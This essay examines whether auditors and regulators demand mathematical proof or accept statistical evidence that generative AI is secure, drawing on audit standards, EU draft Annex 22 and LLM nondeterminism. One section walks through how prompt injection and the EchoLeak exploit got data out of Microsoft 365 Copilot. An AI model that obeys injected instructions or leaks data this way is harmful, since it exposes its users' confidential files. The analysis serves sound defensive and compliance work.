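# Proof or statistics: what regulators and auditors accept as evidence that generative AI is secure

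## The argument that compliance requires proof

In computer security, compliance means meeting the requirements set by a law, standard or contract, and being able to show this to someone outside the firm. Firms have long done this with ordinary software, but have much less practice with generative AI models, which produce text, code or other content by sampling from learned probabilities. An auditor might ask a company how it knows that its AI assistant, which reads incoming email and can search customer files and send messages, will not leak a file. The company might answer that it has tested the assistant heavily, that it follows written procedures, or that some part of the system makes a leak impossible. Some engineers and researchers now argue that only the last answer is enough, and that compliance will therefore push firms toward security they can prove.

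### Controls, and who asks about them

A control is a technical or human measure meant to prevent or detect a particular failure or attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of controls, and one of the definitions in its glossary entry for *security control* covers "management, operational, and technical controls". Examples include a filter that scans outgoing mail for account numbers and a rule that a supervisor must approve every message with an attachment. A company may also treat the model itself as a control by instructing it never to disclose customer data and counting that instruction as a safeguard.

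A regulator asks whether a company's controls work in order to decide whether the company has broken the law. Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, a company must be able to demonstrate its compliance at any time, without waiting for a specific request, according to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle*. The Greek authority also calls this "proving" compliance, but it means producing documents and reasons that satisfy an official, not a mathematical proof.

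A certifier compares the company with a published standard. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to others. An auditor gives an opinion, as in the SOC 2 examination, which American accountants carry out on firms that provide services to other businesses. The fuller "type 2" report covers whether the firm's controls were suitably designed and operated effectively over a stated period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the controls have to provide "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The report's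 readers include current and prospective customers, business partners and regulators who know enough about the system to understand it. Customers mostly want to know whether to trust the firm with their data.

Auditors will soon have to decide what evidence to accept from the largest AI developers. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire, by the end of the month, an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* ("Super Intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI) describes a project to adapt the institute's controls to AI assistants and agents. Such an auditor might use the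 adapted controls, but NIST was still developing them in October 2026.

### How the assistant writes, and how an attacker steers it

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces both the assistant's replies to customers and the commands it uses to open customer files. Because the draw is random, the same email can produce different replies at different times.

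An engineer can remove the randomness from a model's output by setting it to always pick the most probable token. In principle, the same input then always produces the same output, but that output is not necessarily safe. If a certain email makes the model leak a file, it will leak the file every time it receives that same input.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker. For example, a stranger emails a company asking it to look up a client's account and send the details to an address in the email. The model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email as a single run of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a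 web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's input so that the database never executes that input. A language model has no equivalent boundary, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that the residual risk, which remains after all controls are in place, will have to be managed through design and operation.

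A commercial product has already failed in nearly the way the auditor fears. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft early in 2025. The attacker sent one email, which got past Microsoft's classifier for injection attempts because it was worded as an ordinary request to its human recipient. When an employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's files and wrote confidential data into the web address of an image. Microsoft's filter removed links written in the usual notation but missed a variant. The user's browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address on request, and it delivered the data to the attacker without anyone having to click on anything. Microsoft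 fixed the flaw in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The software developer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that such leaks become possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. The email assistant has all three by design. EchoLeak also matters for the argument about proof because the data got out even though the link filter and the list of approved sites were fixed rules in conventional software and behaved consistently.

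### What the company could show the auditor

**A proof** is a mathematical demonstration that a stated property holds for every input that stated assumptions allow. For the email assistant, the property might be that no message to an outside address ever contains text from a customer file. Such a proof is attractive because it would cover emails that no tester has imagined. But it would cover only the property as written. If the property concerns messages, the proof would remain valid even if the customer file leaked through the web address of an image.

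**A measured failure rate** comes from a sample. The company feeds the assistant *n* test emails and counts the leaks. Suppose it finds none. Few auditors would take that to mean that the assistant never leaks, but it does limit how often the assistant can be leaking. Let *p* be the true rate of leaks on emails of this kind, and let the trials be independent. The chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now pick a small probability *a*, and find the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to *a*:

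upper bound = 1 − *a*^(1/*n*)

This is the highest failure rate still compatible with a test that finds no leaks, at confidence 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.05, the confidence is 95%, meaning that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of that size would produce at least one leak more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* for all but small samples.

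By this formula, at 95% confidence, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, and no finite number of trials brings it to zero. If the assistant handles 10,000 emails a day, a bound of 0.1% allows up to ten leaks a day.

The calculation also assumes that the test emails resemble the ones the assistant will receive in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model, how the tester picks the inputs, the rule for scoring the outputs and the threat the tester has in mind. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57% for similar prompts, but the result gives no bound for an email that an attacker has spent a week refining.

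Kaur still sees value in such tests, which are good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts them by a factor of only 1.3.

**A record that the company followed a process** might include design reviews, approval logs, training certificates and dated test reports. It supports the claim that people did what the company said they would do, but it may not show much about the product. IAF and ISO's *IAF ISO Communique Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* states that ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not for its products.

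Records can reveal failures that attack tests miss. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a deployment of AI agents for identity checks on applicants for a consumer credit product. The deployers had learned from the research literature how an attacker might subvert an agent, but not what they would have to prove after the agent had acted. Internal audit then found the most consequential failures. An outdated policy document had led the agents to over-check customers, and the agents' actions were logged, but nobody could trace the logs to specific decisions.

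Records are also only as reliable as the people who keep and check them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates under ISO 27001, the international standard for information security management. Delve rejects the accusation. According to The American Bazaar, it says that it offers templates and does not issue compliance reports itself, and that customers can choose their own auditor. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, says on its page about SOC reports, *System and Organization Controls*, that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name.

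### The argument and its missing premise

The case for proof runs as follows.

1. Rules and audits accept a security control only on evidence that it holds in every case.
2. No test of a generative model gives such evidence against an attacker.
3. Proof can give it.

Conclusion: compliance pushes firms to rest security on what they can prove.

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, makes this argument most fully, for AI agents that trade securities. Rashie describes finance as a domain that demands "absolute, mathematically verifiable compliance guarantees". The main example is the market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires brokers to stop orders above preset credit or capital limits before the orders reach the market, using controls that the broker alone directs. A filter built on a second language model might block 99.9% of forbidden trades, but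 Rashie argues that it would still fail the rule because some trades could get through. Rashie proposes translating the firm's policies into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and releasing an order only after the checker confirms that it respects every limit. But the rule, as Rashie quotes it, requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and a reasonably designed control can still fail occasionally.

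Other sources also support premise 1 only loosely. Muth and Margraf (2026) write in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* that a compliance audit "requires deterministic evidence and verifiable facts". They are discussing AI that carries out audits under a German security standard, and they worry that it will get the facts or the reasoning wrong. It is sensible to require accuracy from an auditor's tools, but that is a much weaker demand than requiring every control to work every time, since a log entry showing that a control failed is also a verifiable fact. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and comparable frameworks demand a demonstration of safety without putting a number on acceptable risk or giving a method for verifying it. Premise 1 has firmer support in a regulator's own text, a draft EU rule on AI in medicines manufacturing that depends on whether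 a model is deterministic.

Premise 2 is easier to defend. The zero-failure formula assumes that inputs are drawn at random from some population, but attackers do not choose their inputs at random. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that probabilistic safeguards fall short of strong guarantees because determined and patient attackers can always find a way around them. No one has shown this for every system, but premise 2 requires only that a clean test cannot rule out a bypass, which is plainly true.

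Whether premise 3 holds depends largely on what the proof is about. Securosis' *AI Security Invariants* notes that a company can formally verify a policy governing access to its cloud systems, while control over the model's behaviour remains less than certain. Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a program or model satisfies an exact specification. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, offers a proof that agents built to a particular design act correctly and record every decision in a ledger, with healthcare billing as one of two worked cases. The guarantee covers only suitable domains, which a human expert must first define in formal terms. That is practical for billing codes but not for the contents of a stranger's email, so the company with the email assistant would do better to seek proof about the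 software that controls whether a message can be sent.

One can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Premise 2 rules out tests, but the company can offer other evidence, such as its records, a cap on how many files the assistant can open in an hour, a supervisor who reads each attachment, or a reasoned case that the remaining risk is tolerable. The argument needs a further premise, which its advocates seldom state, that regulators and auditors will accept only proof. The word "only" in premise 1 seems to supply it, but the sources behind premise 1 mostly establish that a firm must be able to show how it complies. Auditors have also always had to deal with human controls, such as the supervisor, for which no one demands mathematical proof.

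Proof is also not the only way to satisfy an auditor who insists on certainty. David C relays a suggestion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the customer files until it had finished. David C adds that where the remaining security risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong tool. A company that takes this advice might comply without proof by giving its assistant less to do.

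## What regulators mean by a deterministic system

The draft EU rule on AI in medicines manufacturing is the clearest case of a regulator asking for determinism. The European Commission published it for consultation in July 2025 as Annex 22 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that medicines factories have to meet. Under the draft, factories should not use generative models for critical work, partly because they may give different answers to the same question. People use "deterministic" for at least four different properties, so whether the draft demands proof depends on which one is meant.

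### Four properties with one name

| Property | What it would mean for the email assistant | How the assistant could have it and still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic output | The same email and files always produce the same reply | Its one reply to a certain email contains a customer's file |
| Fixed parameters | The numbers that the model learned in training do not change during use | The weakness was already there when training ended |
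| Readable rules | A person can read the instructions that decide what happens | The instructions have a gap that nobody noticed |
| Guarantee over all inputs | No email, whatever its wording, produces a reply containing a customer's file | The file leaves by some route other than a reply |

Only the guarantee is something a proof establishes, and none of the other properties implies it. If *f*(*x*) is the assistant's reply to an email *x*, deterministic output means that each *x* has exactly one *f*(*x*), and a guarantee means that every *f*(*x*) belongs to a set of safe replies. An assistant that leaked a file in response to every email could still have deterministic output.

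Fixed parameters guarantee even less, because a language model's replies can still vary when software draws each token at random. Readable rules are more useful, because a person can work through them case by case, and programs built from them are the easiest to prove things about. But a rule can be readable without having been proved correct. In the EchoLeak attack, Microsoft's filter on outgoing links was a fixed rule in conventional software, and it missed one way of writing a link.

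### What draft Annex 22 asks for

The six-page draft of *Annex 22* is a joint text by the EU and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include medicines inspectorates well beyond the EU. It covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For example, a model might examine photographs of filled vials and reject the cracked ones. The model must be static, so it cannot keep learning during use, and its output must be deterministic. The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from critical applications. Factories may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

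The draft therefore requires fixed parameters and deterministic output, but not readable rules. It applies only to models that were trained rather than explicitly programmed, so nobody can look up the rule behind the vial inspector's decisions. As a partial substitute, the factory must record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, and someone must review whether those features were relevant.

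The draft also does not require a guarantee over all inputs. Under section 4, the factory chooses metrics such as sensitivity (here, the share of cracked vials that the model rejects) and specificity (the share of sound vials that it accepts). Before testing starts, an expert in the process sets a pass mark for each metric, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. If human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials, a model that catches 92% could pass.

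Under Section 5, the test data must cover both common and rare variations, and each subgroup must contain enough examples to calculate the metrics with "adequate statistical confidence". The draft gives no figure for this. Suppose the test set contains 50 cracked vials and the model rejects them all. The model might still miss up to 5.8% of cracked vials, by the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 cracked vials, and a well-run factory may not have that many.

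Other sections allow for failures in use. The factory should consider having the model mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low, and the factory must keep monitoring the model's performance and watch for changes in the inputs. So even the text that most explicitly requires determinism allows statistical evidence of performance, much as medical device regulators do when they approve products on measured accuracy.

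The draft's tests, however, cover the ordinary variation of a production line, such as a cracked vial, and not inputs designed to fool the model, so they leave open what evidence an inspector would accept that a model can withstand an attack. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since asked experts whether Annex 22 needs to deal with tampering and unauthorised access, or whether Annex 11, on computerised systems, already covers them.

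### Three hard cases

Suppose the vial inspector is wrong about 3% of vials. It still meets both of the draft's general conditions, since its parameters are fixed and it gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same image. It misjudges the same images every time, so the 3% is the share of vials that produce such images, not the chance of a wrong verdict on each vial. Which vials arrive is a matter of chance, so a deterministic model still needs statistical testing. If it makes 30 errors on 1,000 test images, the factory can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on similar images is below about 4.1%.

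A deterministic model can also give different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Two photographs of the same vial will differ slightly in light or angle, so they are different inputs. The model may accept the vial in one and reject it in the other and still meet the definition.

Repeated errors can be hard to see, too. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that graded the risk of manufacturing incidents. It had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. When words it had learned, such as "sterile", were missing, the tool graded the incident low or at best medium. Quality staff approved every grade because each looked reasonable on its own. The reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared several months of results.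 Some of those incidents should have been graded high, and making the tool's output perfectly repeatable would not have helped.

In practice, always picking the most probable token is not enough to make a language model's output deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, reports a test on a large open model from the Qwen family. He sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

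The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1 when adding it to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

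He rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. On a smaller model, however, 1,000 requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of the two repeatable versions. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have built on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

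Changing the hardware can still alter the replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, again without random sampling. Accuracy varied substantially between them in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all in a 32-bit format. A company that wants to replay an incident on newer chips would have to plan for such differences.

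These results show that whether a system meets the draft's definition depends on what counts as an input. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is already deterministic if the input includes everyone's requests, but each user sees only their own. Random sampling raises the same issue. The software usually calculates its "random" draws from a starting number, called a seed, so an engineer who records the seed can repeat the draws. If the seed is part of the input, even a model that samples can have a deterministic output.

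A factory could thus freeze a language model, run it on software that gives repeatable results, and meet both of the draft's general conditions. The draft would still exclude the model, because it excludes language models by name. It introduces that exclusion with the words "Following the above", but the exclusion does not follow from the two conditions.

The drafters have other reasons. In *Innovation and Regulation*, McGhee (2026) summarises a talk by Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting group. The summary, which is not an official position, lists the concerns that language models present false statements in confident language and tend to give an answer when the right output would be "I don't know". Both concerns are about whether the output is right, and a repeatable model can have both faults.

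*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that a repeatable model can still be wrong. Repeatability does not make a model secure either, because it does not prevent prompt injection.

In the last case, by contrast, a program has to be unpredictable to be secure. When a bank's server creates a secret key for a customer's session, it must not produce the same key for the same request, or an attacker could work out the key and read the traffic.

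Programs that use randomness can also have guarantees that hold for every input. Software that generates some kinds of cryptographic key needs large primes, and it often checks candidates with the Miller–Rabin test. The test picks a number at random and uses it in a calculation that every prime passes. Any odd number that is not prime has at most a 1/4 chance of passing. After 40 independent rounds, the probability of a wrong answer is at most 4⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in 10²⁴.

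That bound is a theorem, and it holds even if an attacker chooses the number being tested, as long as the attacker cannot predict the random picks. Fixing the picks in advance would make the test deterministic but less secure, because an attacker who knew them could construct a non-prime that passes.

### Why an inspector would still want repeatability

Repeatability makes incidents easier to investigate. Suppose the email assistant has leaked a file and the company has kept the email, the files and the settings. If the output is deterministic, an investigator can reproduce the leak, then delete one sentence of the email at a time until the leak stops. A log would show what the assistant did, but not which sentence caused it. With a model that samples, the investigator would have to run each version many times and compare how often it leaked.

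For the same reason, testers need only one run to see how a deterministic assistant responds to a given email under given conditions. If the assistant samples its responses and leaks data in one run out of 100 on that email, a single run will miss the leak 99% of the time. Showing that the leak rate is below 1% would take hundreds of runs on that email without a leak.

Change control may be the best reason to want determinism. The draft requires a factory to document any change to a tested model or the system around it, decide whether to retest, and use effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. With deterministic outputs, the factory could rerun a stored set of inputs every morning and look for differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites earlier work that used such comparisons to detect whether a provider had swapped in a cheaper or less precise version of a model. A small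 set could miss a change that affects only other inputs, but a difference in the outputs would be a clear reason to investigate.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, explains that this matters so much in medicines manufacturing because validation tests are informative only if the system stays sufficiently like the one tested. Auditors rely on unchanged software in much the same way. A factory that rents a language model over the internet may not be able to claim this continuity, because the vendor can change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters without the factory noticing.

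Repeatability also helps to establish who is responsible. When nobody can reproduce a failure, the factory can blame the vendor's model, the vendor can blame the factory's instructions, and both can blame chance. A replay can narrow down the cause, but it does not settle who must answer to the regulator. Drapeau notes that a supplier's paperwork has never relieved the manufacturer of that duty.

### Industry's objections and the reopened exclusion

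In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the regulators to drop the limits on scope. It argued that factories should be able to use dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications after rigorous evaluation, if a risk assessment justifies it. ISPE also objected that the draft sorts applications into critical and non-critical without explaining what "direct impact" means, whereas the international guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree.

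*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from the international drug makers' federation IFPMA, calls the draft "very prescriptively and restrictively" worded. It adds that regulators may hold digital systems to higher standards than people because the systems are less familiar to them. Drapeau points out that drug makers already validate tests that use living cells and naturally give variable results. They also rely on staff, who are not asked to be deterministic and may judge the same evidence differently on different days. Drug makers control both kinds of variation with procedures, training, acceptance limits and monitoring.

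The comparison is a good argument that varying output alone should not disqualify a system. It is a weaker argument for allowing language models, and Drapeau acknowledges the obstacles. A factory cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data of a model that somebody else trained on much of the web. The probability that a model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true, so a confidence threshold may not catch its mistakes. A model's explanation of its own decision is also generated output, and may not describe how it reached that decision. All these problems would remain even if the model always gave the same output for the same input.

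The regulators are now reconsidering. In its notes of a February meeting with industry, EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group at EMA, described the drafters' main task in the Bioprocess Online interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). They have to decide whether the text can shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to how the model affects product quality and patient safety and how a factory can reduce the risks.

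In the talk that McGhee summarises, Alstrup set out three options for regulators: keep the ban, allow language models with human review, or allow them with technical guardrails. Alstrup doubted that people can review large volumes of AI output well, because research suggests that they become less vigilant when the output is usually right.

EMA held a workshop on these questions on June 30 and July 1, 2026. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists what EMA asked the experts. One question was what type and level of evidence, such as validation data, stress tests and failure analyses, would show that guardrails are reliable enough to permit generative AI. Another was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Neither question presupposes proof, though the second leaves open whether some uses should stay off limits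 whatever the evidence.

According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry associations were to present all six topics on the first day. The drafting group met in private on the second day. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but it does not appear to have published one.

In February, EMA told industry to expect the final annex by the end of 2026. By June the planned date was early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. Pharmaceutical Online confirmed on November 4 that the annex was still a consultation draft, so the exclusion is still a proposal that its drafters may soften.

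### The Purolea letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cited a drug maker over its use of AI, for reasons unrelated to determinism. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, followed an inspection of a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Most of the letter concerns more traditional failings. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released its products without testing them for microbes.

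Purolea had also used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA told the owner that a firm may use AI to help create documents but must check that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. Purolea had not done so, and FDA cited it under 21 CFR 211.22(c), which concerns the duties of the quality unit. The firm had also failed to validate its manufacturing process before distributing its drugs. When the inspectors raised this, the owner said the AI agent had never mentioned that the law required validation.

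By then the firm had stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. FDA did not ask for deterministic output, a measured error rate or a proof. It would have raised the same objection if the agents had produced identical documents every time. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

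The letter does not specify how thorough the review has to be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) suggests that a firm might check less as it shows its tool to be more reliable. But without guidance on what counts as adequate validation, quality staff who may be held responsible for a mistake have little reason to check less.

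## How auditors test an automated control

Like medicines inspectors, auditors of company accounts rely on unchanged software. *AS 2201* sets out when they may do so. It is the US standard for auditing a listed company's internal control over financial reporting, meaning the controls that keep its accounts reliable. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that audit listed companies. The standard covers accounts rather than attacks, but it explains unusually explicitly why auditors can trust a program after fewer tests than they would need for a person.

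### Sampling people and testing programs

With the email assistant, for example, a supervisor must approve every message with an attachment, and a filter blocks any outgoing message that contains a customer's account number. An auditor asks whether each control would achieve its purpose if it worked as intended, and then whether it worked that way in practice.

One approval by the supervisor is weak evidence about the next. The supervisor may be careful in March and rushed in December, or may hand the job to a deputy who has not read the policy. The auditor therefore picks messages from across the year and checks that someone with the authority to approve each one did so.

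The filter applies the same instructions to every message. If it blocks one test message with an account number in the usual format, it will block every other message that its instructions treat the same way, in any month. The auditor can therefore test each relevant kind of message once, such as one with the number in the body and one with the number in an attachment. That takes far less work than sampling a year's traffic. It is still not proof, because the tester may not think of every kind. For example, a tester who tried only the usual way of writing a link would have passed the Microsoft filter that failed in EchoLeak.

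Under AS 2201, the evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk that the control will fail and on how much would go wrong if it did. An automated control generally counts as lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the company's general IT controls work. Those general controls govern who can change programs, who has access to them and how the computers run. The auditor also has to consider how complex the control is and how much judgment it involves. Unlike a filter that looks for a string of digits, a language model that decides whether a message is confidential makes a judgment every time, so the auditor has a reason to treat the model more like a control that depends on a person than like the filter.

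### Relying on an earlier test

The standard goes further for entirely automated controls. Because human failure generally cannot break them, paragraphs B28 to B33 allow a strategy called benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may skip those tests and still conclude that the control works if two conditions are met. First, the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. Second, the auditor must verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline. The PCAOB adopted the standard in 2007, and amendments due to take effect on December 15, 2026 leave these paragraphs unchanged.

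Unchanged code may not be enough to show that a control still works, because a program can depend on data stored elsewhere. The standard gives the example of a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. Changing the table would change the results even if the program stayed the same.

The auditor also has to set a new baseline from time to time, partly because the business can change while the control stays the same. Suppose a programmer assumed that a file would hold only positive amounts. The control stops being effective when credits, which are negative, start to appear. The program hasn't changed since it passed its test, but it never handled negative amounts correctly. A proof covering every possible entry would have exposed the flaw at the start. The standard doesn't require such a proof, but has the auditor test again after a period that depends partly on the consequences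 of an error.

### How a generative model fares

Before benchmarking a control, the auditor weighs three risk factors. A generative model tends to rate poorly on all three, though a company can partly correct this.

The auditor considers how far the control corresponds to a defined program within the application. If the control is a filter, an engineer can point to its code and test it in isolation. An instruction telling the model never to disclose customer data is defined text, but whether the model follows it depends on numbers learned in training, and the same numbers produce all its other output. Nobody can point to a separate part of the model that enforces the instruction. The auditor could define the control as the whole model plus its instructions, but then any change to either would change the control.

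Stability, meaning few changes from period to period, is a bigger practical problem. COSO, whose framework underlies US internal-control audits, warns in its guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) that models, prompts and settings can change rapidly and sometimes without visible notice. In one of the guidance's cases, a legal team used a generative model to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had worsened the results, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a bad update could run for weeks before anyone noticed.

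The email assistant's behavior depends on the emails and files it reads, which are therefore something like the rate table. A company can restrict who edits a table of interest rates, but anyone can add to the assistant's inbox by sending an email, and that was all the EchoLeak attacker needed to do. An auditor who had verified that the model, the prompts and the settings were unchanged would have missed the attacker's email.

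The auditor also needs reliable evidence that the program has not changed. For conventional software, this can be a report of the dates on which the company's programs were compiled (converted from source code into a form a computer can run). A company that rents a model over the internet may have little more than the vendor's version name. AS 2201 treats purchased software as especially suitable for benchmarking when the chance of a program change is remote, for instance because the vendor does not let customers access the source code. With a rented model, the same lack of access is a drawback because the customer cannot check whether the vendor has changed the model.

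A company can fix much of this by running a model on its own computers. It can then freeze the model and its instructions and record a hash of the files. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered the files, so it is better evidence than a compilation date.

Benchmarking would still not work as it does for the filter, because the baseline test of the model showed less. One test of the filter covered a whole class of messages, whereas a test of the model covers at most one email, since a slight rewording might get a different result. The auditor could instead carry forward a failure rate. If the frozen model leaked on none of 299 test emails last year, the upper bound of 1% still holds this year for similar emails. The company could then avoid repeating the test, but the auditor would have to check for changes in both the emails and the model.

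Benchmarking is optional, so a control that is unsuitable for it does not fail the audit. The auditor tests the control again instead. These paragraphs therefore give a company a reason to move a control out of the model and into ordinary software, where testing takes less work, but no reason to seek a proof.

### Reasonable assurance and the size of a sample

When auditors retest a control, they often take a sample, which cannot show that the control always works. They do not need to show that, because PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out an auditor's general duties, requires only reasonable assurance. This is the same high but not absolute standard as in a SOC 2 examination. Auditors obtain reasonable assurance by gathering enough good evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion appropriately low. Under AS 2201, a single control can likewise be effective even if it sometimes deviates from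 what the company prescribed.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, accepts some uncertainty because examining every item usually costs too much for the harm it would avoid. The auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations that would still justify the planned reliance on the control. The standard suggests 5% or less when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support it. The auditor also decides how much risk to run that the sample makes the control look better than it is. A footnote mentions a risk of 5% to 10%, which corresponds to a confidence of 95% to 90%. The zero-failure formula then gives these upper bounds:

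| Items tested, with no deviations | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In the standard's example, finding no deviations in a sample of 60 items may be enough to support a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation, but that would raise the upper bound to about 7.7% at 95% confidence, so it would not support a rate of 5% either.

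These guarantees are much weaker than the ones advocates of proof have in mind. After 60 clean items, the supervisor could still be skipping almost one approval in 20. Auditors accept this partly because a deviation from a control doesn't always cause an error in the accounts. A payment that nobody signed for may still be proper, so according to AS 2315, errors can be expected to be rarer than deviations. An audit also combines many tests, and one may catch what another misses.

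Later corrections give less protection against leaks because they cannot bring a file back. At 10,000 emails a day, a leak rate of 5% means 500 leaks a day. The company would need a much lower tolerable rate and so a much larger sample. A supervisor cannot reasonably review 3,000 extra messages for an auditor, but an engineer can run that many test emails through the assistant.

The sample also has to suit the question. The standard requires the auditor to choose items that are likely to be representative, and warns that some procedures cannot find what the auditor is looking for. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books will not reveal debts the company never recorded. Similarly, a sample of last year's emails will not reveal how the assistant would handle a new attack. Auditors already distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from mistakes, and under AS 2201 they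 should assume that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error.

### What COSO advises on generative AI

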